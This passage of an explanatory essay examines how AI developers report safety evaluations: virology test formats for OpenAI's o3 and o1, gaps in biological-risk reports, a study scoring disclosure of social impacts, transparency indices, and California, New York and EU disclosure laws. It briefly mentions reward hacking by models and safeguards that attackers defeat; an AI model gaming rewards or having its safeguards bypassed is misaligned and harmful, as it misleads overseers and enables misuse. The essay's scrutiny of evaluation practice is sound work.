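An improvement in OpenAI's models appeared in one format of the same virology test but not in another. OpenAI asked o3 and its predecessor o1 to choose the one right answer to each question, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder format that asked them to find every correct statement in a list, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A record based on OpenAI's report would show no increase in a skill that could help someone make a biological weapon, while one based on SecureBio's results would show a clear increase. OpenAI broke no rule, since it stated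 which format it used and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. But readers of that report could not have known that the easier format might no longer distinguish the two models.

Seven items were missing from all three reports, including a sample question, full details of how the company had tried to get the best performance from the model, and a concrete description of what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Sample questions matter most for private tests. Anthropic used a private test with 33 questions on biological weapons, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the questions tested simple facts or the ability to plan an attack. With so few questions, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

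Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish one question with its sensitive parts removed. If some details are too risky to publish, they suggest that the company show everything to an outside expert, who then publicly confirms that the test was sound. STREAM gives credit for this. The expert's review would not let anyone recalculate a score, but it would show whether the company had a good reason for secrecy.

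The results show that the statement "the developer tested for biological risk" can describe evaluations of very different quality. They don't show how well companies report now, because these reports came out in the spring of 2025, before the checklist existed, and Reed and colleagues chose companies that already disclosed more than most. The researchers' impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time.

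### Who reports bias, energy use and working conditions

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) draws on 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. It covers seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Anka Reuel also led the study of missing settings in Every Eval Ever.

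Each source received a score from 0 to 3 for how much detail it provided. A report that didn't mention a subject got 0, and a vague statement that the company checks for bias got 1. A benchmark result with little explanation got 2, and an evaluation that a reader could properly understand got 3. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

The gap is real but smaller than it looks, because the researchers selected the two groups of sources differently. They included developers' reports whether or not they mentioned bias or privacy, and gave them zeros for everything they left out. They found outside papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, and kept only peer-reviewed ones. A paper found by searching for bias evaluations will nearly always have something detailed about bias. The outside papers could hardly have averaged 2.64 if each had received zeros for the subjects it didn't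 study. The figures show that good outside work exists on these subjects, but they don't show that a typical outsider is more than three times as open as a typical developer.

The study's quarterly scores, weighted by the number of models in each quarter, average 0.56 for the 186 release reports, not 0.77. The 0.77 figure may include reports that developers published later. By either figure, the average developer provided less than a vague mention of each subject.

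Average detail on environmental impact fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for its early models but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release. The decline has been uneven, and average detail across all seven subjects rose from 0.28 to 0.66 between the second and third quarters of 2025, although the later figure covers only 11 models.

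Ten interviews with people at companies and non-profits that develop models help to explain the gaps. One person from a company said that social evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said that companies report nothing about the environment because they don't want to look bad. Ten people can't speak for the whole industry, but the interviews are more direct evidence of selective disclosure than the scores alone, because a low score could also mean that nobody had done the test.

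Outsiders can test a model for bias, but they rely on the developer to report how much electricity it used to train the model and what it paid the people who labelled the data. Independent testing can't replace this information if developers stop reporting it. Only 8% of the developers' reports mentioned the data labellers at all, and outside studies mentioned them almost as rarely.

### Why a better grade need not mean a safer model

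Reuel and colleagues measured what companies disclose, while Gray Swan measures how models behave. A company's disclosure score can therefore improve without any change in its models. Meta had the highest average for environmental reporting among the providers Reuel and colleagues sampled, 2.75 out of 3, but that doesn't mean its models used less energy than other providers' models. The researchers say they assessed whether companies reported evaluations, not the quality of those evaluations.

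The Foundation Model Transparency Index also measures disclosure. According to Reuel and colleagues, it scores developers on 100 indicators, from the materials that go into a model to what happens after its release. It covers whether a developer has reported on risks, but in much less detail than Reuel and colleagues' own study. Suppose one company reports that attackers defeat its safeguards 60% of the time, and another publishes nothing about a model whose safeguards fail 5% of the time. The first company deserves the better transparency score, although its model is easier to misuse. It could raise its score further by publishing more, without changing its model.

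The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) judges companies more broadly. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, chooses the indicators and companies and gathers the evidence. The index also has an independent review panel. Such grades can cover things that no test of a model would reveal, such as whether a company has a plan for emergencies. But a plan is evidence of what a company intends, and a company with an excellent plan may still release a model that behaves badly. The grade also depends on what the institute considers important, and a company that keeps good practices secret may get less credit than it deserves.

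A company's policies are still worth recording because they can affect what outsiders are able to publish. Since the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve developers have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and handle severe risks. None of the frameworks includes a promise not to suppress outside evaluators' findings. This doesn't prove that any company has suppressed a result, and an evaluator's own contract may offer better protection. But METR could publish its report on Anthropic only after the company had removed some of the evidence. Without a public commitment, a reader who finds no bad outside results for a model can't tell whether there were any.

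### What the law makes public

Some governments now require developers to report safety results, but the public doesn't always see them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risks as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage, so a company doesn't have to publish its results on bias or everyday reward hacking.

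The company may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety or security. It must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself, and keep the full version for five years. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments for models it uses internally, and the public has no right to see the summaries. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach.

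The European Union's AI Act relies more on regulators. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for serious risks and record the results in technical documents, which they must give to the EU's AI Office on request. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also send the office a full safety report on each model. They promise to publish a summary only if publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they may leave out sensitive details.

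A European regulator may therefore know much more about a model's safety than anyone who keeps a public record. In California the public gets more information, but a summary can still omit the number of questions, the prompt and the answer format. OpenAI could have described its virology results accurately in such a summary without revealing that o3 was better than o1.
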